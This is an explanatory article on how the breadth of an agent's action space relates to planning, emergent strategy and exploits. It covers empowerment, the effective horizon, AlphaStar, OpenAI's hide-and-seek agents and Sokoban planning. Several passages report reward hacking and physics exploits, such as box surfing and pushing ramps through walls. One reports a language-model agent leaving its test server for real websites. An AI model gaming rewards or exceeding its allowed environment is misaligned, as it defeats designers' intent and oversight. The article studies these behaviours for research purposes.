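# How the breadth of an agent's action space affects planning, strategy and exploits

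## What an action space is, and three ways it can be broad

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. The agent's action space is the set of actions it can choose from at a step. A chess program's action space consists of the legal moves in the current position. A language model connected to software may have a list of tools, which are named operations it can call, such as "search files". It may instead have a command line, where it can type almost anything.

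A broad action space could plausibly make an agent plan further ahead, invent strategies its designers had not thought of, or find unintended ways to score well. Those behaviours could also come from the task, the training, competition with other agents or the ability of the underlying model. These explanations are hard to tell apart partly because "broad" can mean at least three things: how many actions the agent has, how freely it can combine them, and what they can change in the world.

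### A small example and some terms

One example of an agent is a robot on an unbounded grid of square cells. At each step it can stay where it is or move one cell north, south, east or west. The *state* is everything about the world that affects what happens next, here only the robot's cell. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action, given what it observes. A *reward* is a number that scores the result, for instance 1 point when the robot reaches a charging point three cells to the east. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which actions and their results count. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes language-model agents in the same terms, except that the model reads a text rendering of the state, and the policy depends on the prompt as well as the model. One model with two prompts therefore amounts to two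 policies.

*Planning* means choosing an action by predicting and comparing its later consequences. The robot can reach the charging point without planning, by moving east whenever the charging point lies to the east, and its path looks the same as a planned one. In some systems the planning is visible in the design. MuZero, a game-playing program, searches over a model of its environment and picks the action with the best predicted long-run result. Any planning is harder to identify in *model-free reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns by trial and error without receiving or explicitly building such a model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) requires that such an agent form plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. The last condition also matters for language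 models, which can write out a plan and then do something else.

*Emergent behaviour* is behaviour that arises from training or use without anyone specifying it or teaching it directly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the term to the unprogrammed cooperation, competition and negotiation that appeared when several language-model agents worked together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reserves it for behaviour that a group shows but none of its members shows alone. It treats the tool use or locomotion that a single agent develops among rivals as a separate effect of the selection pressure the rivals create. The wider usage suits a question about single agents, but the point about rivals still matters, because a new behaviour in a competitive setting may result more from the competition than from the available actions.

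An *exploit* is a way to score well that the designers did not intend. It depends on a gap between the *proxy reward*, which is the score used to train the agent, and the *true reward*, which is the outcome the designers want. *Reward hacking* is gaining high measured reward by exploiting flaws in the reward, the test or the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) classifies reward hacking by whether the flaw is in the reward or the environment. For example, if the grid robot earns a point each time it arrives at the charging point, it can step off and on again forever, and the designers would fix this by rewriting the reward. If a bug instead lets the robot pass through a wall that was meant to make the task hard, the reward may be perfectly reasonable, and the designers would fix the environment. The boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment's rules together specify the task.

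An *open-ended strategy* is a way of reaching a goal that the designers did not list in advance, in a setting where new ones can keep appearing. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) gives a formal test for such a setting. A system is open-ended to an observer if its outputs are both novel and learnable. They are novel if they become increasingly unpredictable to a model the observer formed at a fixed time, and learnable if seeing more of the history makes them easier to predict. A television that keeps changing channels can be novel, but it isn't learnable, because seeing past channels doesn't help the viewer predict the next one. An agent that presses buttons at random isn't learnable either, no matter how many buttons it has.

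### Option count, composition and reach

*Option count* is the number of distinct actions or tools available at each step. *Composition* is how freely the agent can combine actions into larger ones, as in a program. *Reach* is the set of world states the agent's actions can bring about. Three real systems show how broad an action space can be in one of these ways while being narrow in another.

The Arcade Learning Environment, a standard package for training agents on Atari console games, has 18 actions. The list in the Farama Foundation's *Environments* amounts to nine joystick positions, each with or without the fire button. Some of these actions combine others. For example, "up-right" executes "up" and "right", according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*. The agent can't combine actions any further, and nothing it presses can affect anything outside the game. By default,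 most games offer a smaller set that leaves out the actions with no effect. A single action can also matter a great deal. *Breakout* stays frozen until the player presses fire, so an agent without that button can reach almost nothing in the game, however many joystick positions it has.

*The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which compares ways to present actions to language models, reports that SciWorld, a text environment built around science tasks, offers between 400 and 600 concrete actions at a time. All of them can be generated from 26 *action schemas*, which are templates with blanks, such as "move [object] to [object]". *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that, with n objects, a schema with k blanks yields on the order of n^k concrete actions. A schema with two blanks can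 be filled in 400 ways with 20 objects and 1,600 ways with 40, counting combinations that make no sense. The agent can do the same things whether one counts 26 actions or 500, so the number of options alone is an unreliable measure of breadth.

A command shell is at the opposite extreme, since a language model can receive it as a single tool. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work this way, distinguishes the terminal, which passes text in and out, from the shell, which interprets the commands, and from the command-line tools that the shell runs. Through the shell, an agent can edit files, install software, start processes, read logs, operate remote machines and chain these commands into scripts. How much of this it can do depends on the files, permissions and resource limits within which commands take effect, which the survey calls the runtime. In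 a sealed container without a network, the agent can still combine commands as freely, but the shell loses most of its reach.

### How sequences multiply

An agent with |A| actions at each step and a horizon of H steps has |A|^H possible sequences of actions. Four actions over 10 steps give 4^10, or about 1 million, sequences, and 500 actions give about 10^27. The horizon contributes at least as much to this growth as the number of actions. Doubling the actions from four to eight raises the 1 million to about 1 billion, while doubling the steps from 10 to 20 raises it to about 1 trillion.

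These figures explain why an agent cannot try every plan, but they are much less informative about what it can achieve. Jiang and colleagues warn against conflating the space of plans, which |A|^H counts, with the space of actions or the space of states. The grid robot shows why. Its five actions give 9,765,625 sequences of ten steps, but these end in only 221 different cells, because most sequences are detours to a cell that another sequence also reaches.

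### Measuring reach

The standard formal measure of reach is *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. The idea came partly from board games such as Othello, where players had learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. But counting moves is a crude measure. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* points out that an agent with a hundred actions has no control if they all lead to the same perceived result, whereas an agent has a real choice if it can reliably force the world into either of two distinguishable states.

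The formal definition, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, set out, borrows from the theory of communication. Treat a sequence of n actions as a message that the agent sends, and the state n steps later as the message that arrives. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest amount of information, in bits, that the later state can carry about the actions:

E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; S)

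I is the mutual information between the action sequence and the later state S, and the maximum is taken over all the ways the agent might choose its sequences. Empowerment therefore describes what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a review also titled *Empowerment*, show that in a deterministic world the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the later state minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. In a deterministic world the actions determine the later state, so the second term is zero. The first term is greatest when the agent makes every reachable state equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of their number.

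On the open grid, the robot can reach 13 cells within two steps: the starting cell, the 4 cells at distance one and the 8 cells at distance two. This gives log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. Within n steps, it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. Small changes to the robot show how the three senses of breadth differ.

| Robot | Choices per step | Two-step sequences | Distinct end states | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
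| "Stay" and four moves | 5 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Five copies of every button | 25 | 625 | 13 | 3.70 |
| No "stay" button | 4 | 16 | 9 | 3.17 |
| Any two of the original actions chained into one choice | 25 | 625 | 41 | 5.36 |
| Original buttons, with a pushable box in the next cell | 5 | 25 | 16 | 4.00 |

Duplicate buttons multiply the number of sequences by 25 but don't change empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues treat actions with the same effect as one logical action. The robot that chains actions has as many choices and sequences as the robot with duplicate buttons, yet it reaches 41 cells instead of 13. Some of this gain comes from how steps are counted, since the original robot would reach the same 41 cells if it had four steps instead of two. Chaining fixed moves lets the robot do more in each step. A program with loops and conditions can also react to intermediate results without waiting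 for the agent's next decision.

The box adds possible states but no new actions. A robot that reaches the same cell by two routes may have left the box in different places, and those count as different outcomes. Klyubin and colleagues found that over five steps, a pushable box raises empowerment from 5.93 bits to as much as 7.79, while a box that cannot move lowers it slightly by blocking the way.

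The number of actions does set an upper limit on empowerment. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) note in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that empowerment over T steps can never exceed T·log₂|A|, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible action sequences. This limit is 4.64 bits for the original robot and 9.29 bits for the robot with duplicate buttons, although the duplicates don't increase its empowerment.

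Empowerment also depends on what counts as a state. Turning a page with the left or right hand leads to the same state for someone who perceives only the page, but to different states for someone who also feels their hands move. The original definition counts states as the agent perceives them, so a robot gains no empowerment from pushing a box it cannot see. This is awkward for judging side effects, because an agent can change things it never observes. Song and colleagues instead define the measure over the underlying state of the environment, which brings it closer to the idea of reach. The horizon matters too. Over a single step, a robot in a small room can score as high as one in an open field. Over a very long horizon, an agent can get from any cell of a bounded maze to any other, so the measure no longer distinguishes between cells.

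A deeper limit is that empowerment ignores what anyone wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare it with a measure based on the probability of attaining each goal in a set, and they construct environments in which the two measures disagree completely. An interface that gives a person unlimited influence over details irrelevant to all of the goals can score higher on empowerment than one that lets them attain every goal. In their simulations of random environments, the measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

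### Empowerment in language-model agents

An agent that reads web pages and writes text can reach too many states to count. Song and colleagues' method instead uses records of the agent's behaviour. It converts observations and actions into numerical vectors and trains a network to tell the true later observation from observations taken from other runs. The estimate is how much better the network does when it knows which action the agent took. In small text games, where exact values can be calculated, the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values was between 0.80 and 0.94. As in the box example, an agent shut into two squares by immovable boxes scored lowest, and an agent among boxes it could move scored highest.

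The quantity they estimate, *effective empowerment*, averages over the actions the agent takes, whereas the original measure takes the maximum over all the actions it could take. It therefore depends on both the reach of the available actions and the agent's skill in using them. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, effective empowerment in a grid game fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, although the action space had not changed. A difference between two agents on this measure may thus reflect their skill as well as their action spaces.

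One of their experiments isolates reach unusually well. On a modified shopping-administration website, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them before it could do its assigned task. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones −0.094 (the negative value is an artefact of the approximation). The agent had the same clicking and typing actions before and after logging in, but afterwards it could use them on much more of the site.

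The estimates were misleading in other tests. In one set of web tasks, a Qwen model got a high estimate despite performing poorly, because 40 percent of its runs had left the test server for real websites. In a customer-service test, small models invented invalid tool calls, and the estimates counted the variety of error messages as control. So a high estimate is some evidence that an agent's actions make a difference, but weak evidence that the difference is useful.

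### The question in testable form

Ordinary engineering changes rarely show which sense of breadth affects which behaviour, even when the model, training, task, reward and horizon stay the same. A new tool usually adds both an option and some reach, and replacing a tool list with a shell changes all three senses at once. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) is still informative. It held the language model and the tasks fixed and found that one shell far outperformed 83 narrow tools, so a larger option count does not by itself make an agent more capable.

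The grid suggests cleaner tests. If option count alone makes agents plan, adding duplicate buttons that lead nowhere new should produce more planning, as judged by the three conditions above. If composition matters, agents that can chain actions should behave differently from agents with an equally long list of separate actions. To compare them, the experimenter has to decide whether to equalise the number of decisions or the number of elementary moves. If exploits depend on reach, giving an agent a password without changing its tools or reward should make it more likely to score well in ways its designers did not want.

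## How agents find good behaviour among many possible actions

A reinforcement-learning agent usually begins by acting at random, and it can reinforce a good sequence of actions only after performing it by chance. If an agent must perform one particular sequence of ten actions to earn any reward, and has four actions to choose from at each step, about one random attempt in a million succeeds. With the 18 actions of the Atari package, about one in 3.6 trillion does. More options therefore tend to make learning harder at first, and the added difficulty grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

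This calculation assumes that exactly one action is right at each step. For the grid robot with duplicate buttons, five of the 25 choices do the right thing, so its chance of a correct step is still one in five. Extra actions slow random trial and error when they reduce the share of useful actions, but they can also speed it up. If the original robot had a sixth button that ran the whole ten-step sequence, one random press in six would succeed.

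### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, proved how bad this search can get. In an environment with A actions, a horizon of T steps and a single rewarded sequence, a learning algorithm may need about T·A^T/2 steps of experience to have an even chance of success, because it may have to try half of all the sequences. Yet standard algorithms often learn much faster. The researchers explain the difference with a deliberately simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy, which settles the agent's actions one step at a time:

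1. From the current state, try every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the episode ends and record the total reward. Do this m times and average the results.
3. Keep the first action of the sequence with the best average, then move on to the next step.

The total cost is T²·A^k·m steps of experience: T actions to settle, A^k sequences to try for each, m episodes per sequence and T steps per episode. Since m equals A^(log_A m), k and m can share one exponent. That exponent is the *effective horizon*, H:

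H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k)

Here m_k is the smallest number of random continuations that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding the best policy when it tries sequences of length k. Learning then takes T²·A^H steps of experience, so H replaces the full horizon T in the exponent. For example, if an agent has four actions and a horizon of 50 steps, and the algorithm needs 64 random continuations after each single action, then H is 1 + log₄ 64 = 4. Learning takes 640,000 steps, compared with about 3 × 10^31 under the worst-case formula.

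The size of H depends heavily on the reward. If only one sequence of actions earns a reward, random continuations almost never find it, and H is about as long as the full horizon. If every correct action earns a point, H is short and barely grows with the horizon. H stays just as short if the agent receives all its points at the end of the episode, because a correct first action still raises the average score of the random continuations. A delayed reward therefore need not be hard to learn from if random continuations tend to score higher after a correct action.

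To test the measure, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan enumerated every state of 155 deterministic environments: 67 from Atari games, 55 from Procgen (computer-generated game levels) and 33 from MiniGrid (grid worlds). The environments had between 3 and 18 actions. In 104 of them, an agent could behave optimally by always taking the action that gave the best average result when followed by random play. PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, found the best policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

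The effective horizon also predicted how much experience the algorithms needed. Across the environments that each algorithm solved, the rank correlation between predicted and actual steps of experience was 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, another standard algorithm, compared with 0.24 and 0.15 for the worst-case formula. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, which has three actions, the worst-case formula predicts about 10^25 steps of experience. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of roughly 184 million steps. Both algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million, so even this bound was more than 100 times too high.

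These results limit how much the number of actions can matter. For a given k and m, doubling the number of actions multiplies the amount of search needed by 2^k. The search only doubles if trying single actions is enough, but it grows 1,024-fold if the agent must try sequences of ten. New actions may also raise m by making random continuations less informative.

The effective horizon covers only deterministic environments with discrete actions, and it doesn't account for an agent's ability to apply what works in one state to similar states. It also describes the environment rather than the agent, so it cannot show whether an agent plans. Still, the formula suggests that engineers can make learning easier by reducing the number of available actions, reducing the number of decisions, or starting the agent from behaviour that is better than random. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the effective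 horizon also predicted how learning changed when they started PPO from a trained policy.

### Removing and merging actions

Reducing the number of actions is common practice. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) reports that all the top participants in *Doom* and *Minecraft* competitions changed the controls. The *Doom* environment has 38 buttons, which allow about 275 billion combinations, and five continuous controls. The winners of the competition's two tracks used six and 256 actions. A *Minecraft* competition offered 983,040 combinations of discrete controls, plus two continuous ones, and the winning team used ten actions.

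Some changes removed actions that the task did not need, such as sneaking in *Minecraft*. Competitors often removed walking backwards too, because an agent that explores at random keeps switching between forwards and backwards and stays near where it started. Other changes replaced continuous controls with a few fixed settings, such as turning the camera at one set speed. Competitors also made each permitted combination of buttons a single action.

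Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki trained agents with and without these changes and found that the effect of removing actions varied from game to game. In a simple task of steering towards a target with tank-like controls, agents learned more slowly the more buttons they had. In Obstacle Tower, a platform game, agents learned more slowly in every version that let them walk backwards. Removing actions helped most clearly in two small economic tasks in the strategy game *StarCraft II*, where the player gathers resources or trains soldiers. As dilution predicts, cutting the list to the necessary actions improved the score even at the start of training, when the agents were still acting at random. Two other *StarCraft II* tasks, one about navigation and one about combat, showed no such benefit.

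In Atari games, by contrast, agents with all 18 actions generally learned about as well as agents with only the four to nine a game uses. In *Enduro*, a racing game, they did better with all 18, although the extra actions offered nothing new. This fits the case of the duplicate buttons. In *Doom*, agents did better in the harder scenarios when they had more movement options, so having too few actions can also keep an agent from playing well.

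Continuous mouse control kept agents from learning in all but the simplest *Doom* scenario. Merging buttons into single actions had no clear benefit. The researchers advise starting with only the necessary actions and adding others back once the agent can learn.

### Starting with a small set and enlarging it

Farquhar, Gustafson and colleagues (2019), in *Growing Action Spaces*, built a similar idea into a single training run. They arranged the actions in nested sets, each containing all the actions of the smaller ones. An agent with a larger set can still use only the actions in a smaller one, so its best possible result is at least as good, though that result can be hard to find.

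Their method relies on Q-values, which estimate the total reward an agent will collect if it takes a given action in a given state and behaves as well as possible afterwards. The agent begins with the smallest set. Each episode updates the Q-values for the set in use and for all the larger sets, since actions from a small set are also valid in a larger one. When the agent moves to a larger set, each new action starts with the value of a similar "parent" action from the smaller set, plus a correction that the agent learns:

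Q_{ℓ+1}(s, a) = Q_ℓ(s, parent(a)) + Δ_ℓ(s, a)

The researchers first tried this on two classic control problems, Acrobot and Mountain Car. The agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal, lost 1 if it failed to do so within 500 steps, and received a small penalty for using force. The smallest set of actions had only a full-strength push in either direction, and larger sets added weaker pushes. Agents that trained only with the smaller sets reached the goal but wasted force. Agents that started with the largest set almost never reached it and learned to use less force instead. With a growing set, the agent found the goal early and then learned a slower way to reach it that used less force.

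The problem is much larger in *StarCraft* battles. Each soldier can move or attack in eight directions or stop, which makes 17 options. If 80 soldiers act independently, there are about 10^98 joint actions. Farquhar and colleagues first had the whole army share one action, which leaves 17 options. They then split the army by position into two groups and later four, which have 83,521 joint actions.

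Across five battle scenarios, the growing agents consistently won more often than agents trained from scratch with either one group or four. Agents with one group learned quickly but soon stopped improving because they could not position themselves well. Agents that started with four groups explored poorly, especially when outnumbered. The growing agents learned to form a wall or a curve around the enemy and attack from several sides at once.

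Agents needed the larger action set for these formations, since a single group cannot surround anyone. But agents that had this set from the start did worse than agents that gained it later. Splitting the army further, into eight groups, slightly lowered final performance. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that their network may have represented small groups poorly and that some groups were left empty as soldiers died.

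### Splitting actions into parts and bundling them together

Some games need so many actions that an agent cannot score each one separately. The usual solution is to split an action into parts. In *StarCraft II*, an agent can choose what to do, which units should do it and where. Three parts with 100 options each make a million complete actions, but the network has to score only 300 options. Some systems choose the parts independently. Others choose them in order, so that each choice can depend on the earlier ones. For three parts, the probability of a complete action a in state s is then:

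π(a | s) = π(a₁ | s) · π(a₂ | s, a₁) · π(a₃ | s, a₁, a₂)

The order matters because a good location for a new building is usually a bad target for an attack.

AlphaStar, a *StarCraft II* program by the AI company DeepMind, splits its actions in this way and also chooses when to act next. DeepMind (2019) put the average at about 10^26 legal actions per time step when it introduced the program in January of that year. OpenAI Five, a system that beat professional players at the team game *Dota 2*, also builds its actions from several parts. According to Kanervisto and colleagues, the developers of both systems removed some of their game's original actions and replaced continuous controls with fixed settings.

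Splitting actions into parts makes a huge action space manageable for the network, but the agent still has to learn which combinations are good. Kanervisto and colleagues found no significant improvement from choosing the parts in order in their small *StarCraft II* tasks. Their agents learned only simple behaviour in the limited training time, so they rarely needed the finer choices.

The full game is far harder to explore. AlphaStar takes thousands of actions in a game of about ten minutes, and even 1,000 choices among 10^26 options would give 10^26,000 possible sequences. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the paper on the finished system, calls the discovery of new strategies "intractable with naive self-play exploration methods", where self-play means training against copies or earlier versions of the same agent.

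DeepMind treated the large number of options as an obstacle and therefore added other sources of good behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues note that work on the full game has needed human demonstrations, layered control methods and very large amounts of computing. In an October post, DeepMind (2019) described using imitation learning, in which an agent copies recorded behaviour, to stop AlphaStar from forgetting strategies during training. It also trained AlphaStar against agents whose only purpose was to expose its weaknesses. AlphaStar is therefore poor evidence that a large number of options produces new strategies by itself.

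An agent can also have actions that bundle many small steps. *Minecraft* is useful for studying this because an agent can do the same activity with controls at different levels. At the lowest level, it uses the keyboard and mouse as a human player does. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides mouse movements into 1,800 possible sizes and treats each key as a separate symbol. *OpenHA* (2025) compares such raw controls with two higher levels. A motion action is a short instruction such as "go forward" or "turn left". A grounding action names an object and its screen position, for instance to mine a particular log or approach a particular sheep.

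Higher-level actions mainly reduce the number of decisions. If one command replaces 20 key presses, a task that takes 200 presses needs only ten decisions. The agent may lose some fine control, because something else has to turn the command into key presses. *OpenHA* includes a combined model with a fast mode, in which a separate policy carries out the higher-level action, and a slow mode, in which the model writes out the low-level controls as text.

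### The hide-and-seek experiment

One of the best-known examples of emergent strategy comes from agents with only a few kinds of action. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of one to three simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. The arena contained three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and immovable walls and rooms whose layout changed between games.

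An agent could move, grab the nearest object in front of it and lock an object in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The agents could do all three at once, and movement combined forces in two directions with a turning force. If each of these forces had only five levels, for example, there would be 500 combinations of moving, grabbing and locking. But the agents had no special actions for climbing, building or blocking a door.

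The reward included no term for objects either. At each step, the hiders received 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. A game lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers could not move and neither team scored. Both teams learned by self-play, using PPO.

Six strategies appeared one after another. Baker and colleagues give the training times for the first five, and Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* gives the time for the sixth.

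| Strategy | Team | Approximate games played when it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From early in training |
| Building forts from boxes and walls, and locking the boxes | Hiders | 25 million |
| Using ramps to get over the walls of a fort | Seekers | 100 million |
| Moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them | Hiders | 110 million |
| "Surfing" on boxes to reach a fort | Seekers | 380 million |
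| Locking all the boxes before building a fort | Hiders | 458 million |

These figures are approximate. Baker and colleagues also report that their default model took 132.3 million games, or 34 hours of training, to reach the fourth strategy. They had expected progress to end there, and box surfing surprised them.

To surf, a seeker drags a box to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp, jumps onto the box and grabs it. The move action applies a force to the seeker even when it is off the ground, and the grab action binds it to the box, so the seeker can ride the box to the fort and jump in. Surfing combines these two actions with an object and an oversight in the physics, and was not itself provided as an action.

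The hiders' defence only partly worked because one or two hiders often had too little time to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more.

Several other behaviours were plainer exploits. In the first versions of the game, the playing area had no boundary. According to *AI Finds A Way*, the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. A version of OpenAI's own list published by Packt Hub describes the object as a box and the endless running as rare. The researchers stopped it by adding walls and a penalty for leaving the area. In the published experiment, agents lost 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square. This fix limited where the agents could go and changed their reward, but it didn't change which actions they could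 take.

The physics simulator had other weaknesses. Hiders found that pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them into the air. OpenAI's researchers had chosen a short list of actions, but the company acknowledged that they had not known the environment supported some of the agents' strategies.

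### What drove the new strategies

The agents had the same actions in the first game as in the 458-millionth, so the action space alone cannot explain why new strategies kept appearing. What changed was how their opponents behaved. Once the hiders learned to build forts, running around the arena no longer worked for the seekers. The seekers then learned to use ramps, and an ordinary fort no longer protected the hiders. Baker and colleagues call such a sequence of problems, which the agents create for each other, an *autocurriculum*.

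To see what happens without competition, researchers trained agents in a similar environment with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. When the reward counted only the positions of boxes, a single agent learned to move around and push boxes. When it counted more features of the environment, the agents moved the boxes much less. Neither reward produced anything like the purposeful building of shelters. The comparison supports the importance of competition, but it doesn't isolate the effect of competition because the researchers replaced the whole objective. Training one team against opponents that never improve would isolate it better.

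Changing the competitive objective also changed the agents' strategies. In one version, seekers earned points by collecting food, and hiders lost the same number. While the seekers could not move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and trapped them there with long boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food.

The layout of the arena also affected which strategies appeared. With randomly placed walls, all six strategies appeared even when each team had one member and the number and shape of the boxes were fixed. Without walls, agents went through four stages when team sizes ranged from one to three, but only two when each team always had one agent. In the one-agent case, if the starting positions still varied, the hiders used boxes as movable shields. The walls changed what the agents could build with the boxes and what problems they faced, without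 giving them any new actions.

Baker and colleagues never added or removed a whole type of action in an otherwise identical game. The closest case is an arena in which agents could lock boxes but not ramps, though it also had a simpler layout and fewer objects. The hiders could not lock the ramp at the edge, so they achieved the same goal by pulling it into their room and blocking the doors with boxes. In another variation, each agent had its own lock instead of sharing one with its team, and training needed far more games.

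A later study, *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023), let the agents fly like drones. It also used different learning algorithms for the two teams and a planned sequence of training tasks, so a comparison with the original cannot isolate the effect of flying.

The amount and method of training mattered even when the actions stayed the same. When Baker and colleagues cut the batches of experience used to update their network from 64,000 samples to 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached the fourth strategy. During training, a second network estimated how well each agent was doing. When that network received only the agent's own observations, rather than information about the whole arena, the agents didn't get past the third strategy.

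The evidence suggests that competition kept creating new problems and that movable objects gave the agents ways to solve them. Many of the solutions required moving and grabbing, since an agent that cannot grab a box cannot surf on it. But the agents had only three types of action, so the experiment does not show what would have happened with ten.

Baker and colleagues expected this version of the game to produce no more than the six strategies they had seen, so it was not fully open-ended. The agents' skills also transferred weakly to other tasks. Training on hide-and-seek gave them an advantage on three of five new tests, but on a test of building a shelter they learned slightly more slowly than untrained agents. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist interviewed by Quanta Magazine, questioned whether such work aims at agents that fit one niche or agents that can solve new problems. The shelter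 test suggests that these agents were closer to the first kind.

### Surprising strategies with few options

Go also shows that an agent can surprise experts with far fewer options than AlphaStar's 10^26. A Go board has 361 points, so a player has at most 361 places to put a stone on each turn. In 2016, the DeepMind program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge, although players learn to make this type of move on the third or fourth line.

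In *AI Finds A Way*, David Silver, who was with DeepMind's team at the match, recalls that Go players thought one of AlphaGo's moves might have been a mistake by the operator. AlphaGo won the game. Its advantage was in judging the consequences of a move that any player could have made. Silver attributes such discoveries to self-play, in which the program tries new ideas, keeps those that work and builds on them millions of times. During 40 days of training, the later program AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries. It then dropped some of them in favour of new ones, which top players now study.

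Go has at most 361 placements per turn, but the number of possible games is vast because these choices multiply over many turns. AlphaGo's Move 37 therefore shows only that an agent can make a surprising choice without having an enormous number of options at each turn.

Poker experts had also undervalued a familiar option. In 2017, the program Libratus beat leading professionals partly by making bets far larger than the pot. The rules had always allowed such bets, but strong players associated them with bad play. Noam Brown, who led the project, says they have since become much more common in high-stakes games.

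In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can only cooperate or defect. Defecting scores higher in any single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *AI Finds A Way* describes agents that trained independently and always defected. Researchers then trained agents with LOLA, a method that accounts for how an agent's actions will affect what its opponent learns. With the same two options, these agents arrived at tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and defecting only after the other player has defected. Agents trained with a later method, M-FOS, which needs no explicit model of the opponent, found a way to extort the other player that game theorists had described only about a decade earlier.

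## Whether more actions make an agent plan

The clearest evidence that an agent can learn to plan without a built-in planner comes from Sokoban, a game with four moves. The player steps up, down, left or right around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Stepping into a box pushes it one square unless something blocks it. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there for good. If that corner isn't a target, the player has usually lost the level.

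Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known method solves all such problems quickly. The player never has more than four moves to choose from, so the difficulty comes from the layout of the level and from moves the player cannot undo.

### An agent that plays better after waiting

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a type of network called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, to play Sokoban. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Each update changes a square's numbers based on the current board and the numbers for nearby squares. The standard version has three layers of this memory and updates them three times before each move.

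The training was model-free. The agent earned 10 points for completing a level and 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for each box it pushed off a target and 0.01 points per step, and each attempt ended after 120 steps. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 percent of levels it had not seen. A standard image-processing network solved 96 percent, and I2A, which simulates possible futures, solved 84 percent.

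An agent can also score well through good habits, so Guez and colleagues looked for other signs of planning, such as the ability to handle unfamiliar situations. When they tested the agent on levels with seven boxes after training it on levels with four, its success rate fell by 3.5 percent, compared with 18.5 percent for a smaller version of the network.

In another test, the researchers made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change during these steps, but the network kept updating its memory. This extra time raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 percent. A simpler recurrent network, without the board-shaped memory, did not improve.

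*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports a similar gain of 4.7 percent from six such "thinking steps", with a slight decline beyond 16. The agent had the same four moves with or without the extra time, which helped most on levels with long solutions and on those where short-sighted play goes wrong early. On the latter, the agent tended to push its first box onto a target about four steps too soon, and six thinking steps prevented this mistake.

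### Finding plans inside the network

Complicated rules of thumb might also produce this behaviour. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues therefore examined the memory of a DRC agent, trained for 250 million steps on eight-by-eight boards, to see whether it met the three conditions for planning: forming plans, evaluating them and acting on them.

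They guessed that a planner in Sokoban would keep track of two things for each square:

- *Agent approach direction*: whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive.
- *Box push direction*: whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction the next push will go.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after the agent had finished the level. They then trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers, to predict these labels from the network's memory at an earlier moment.

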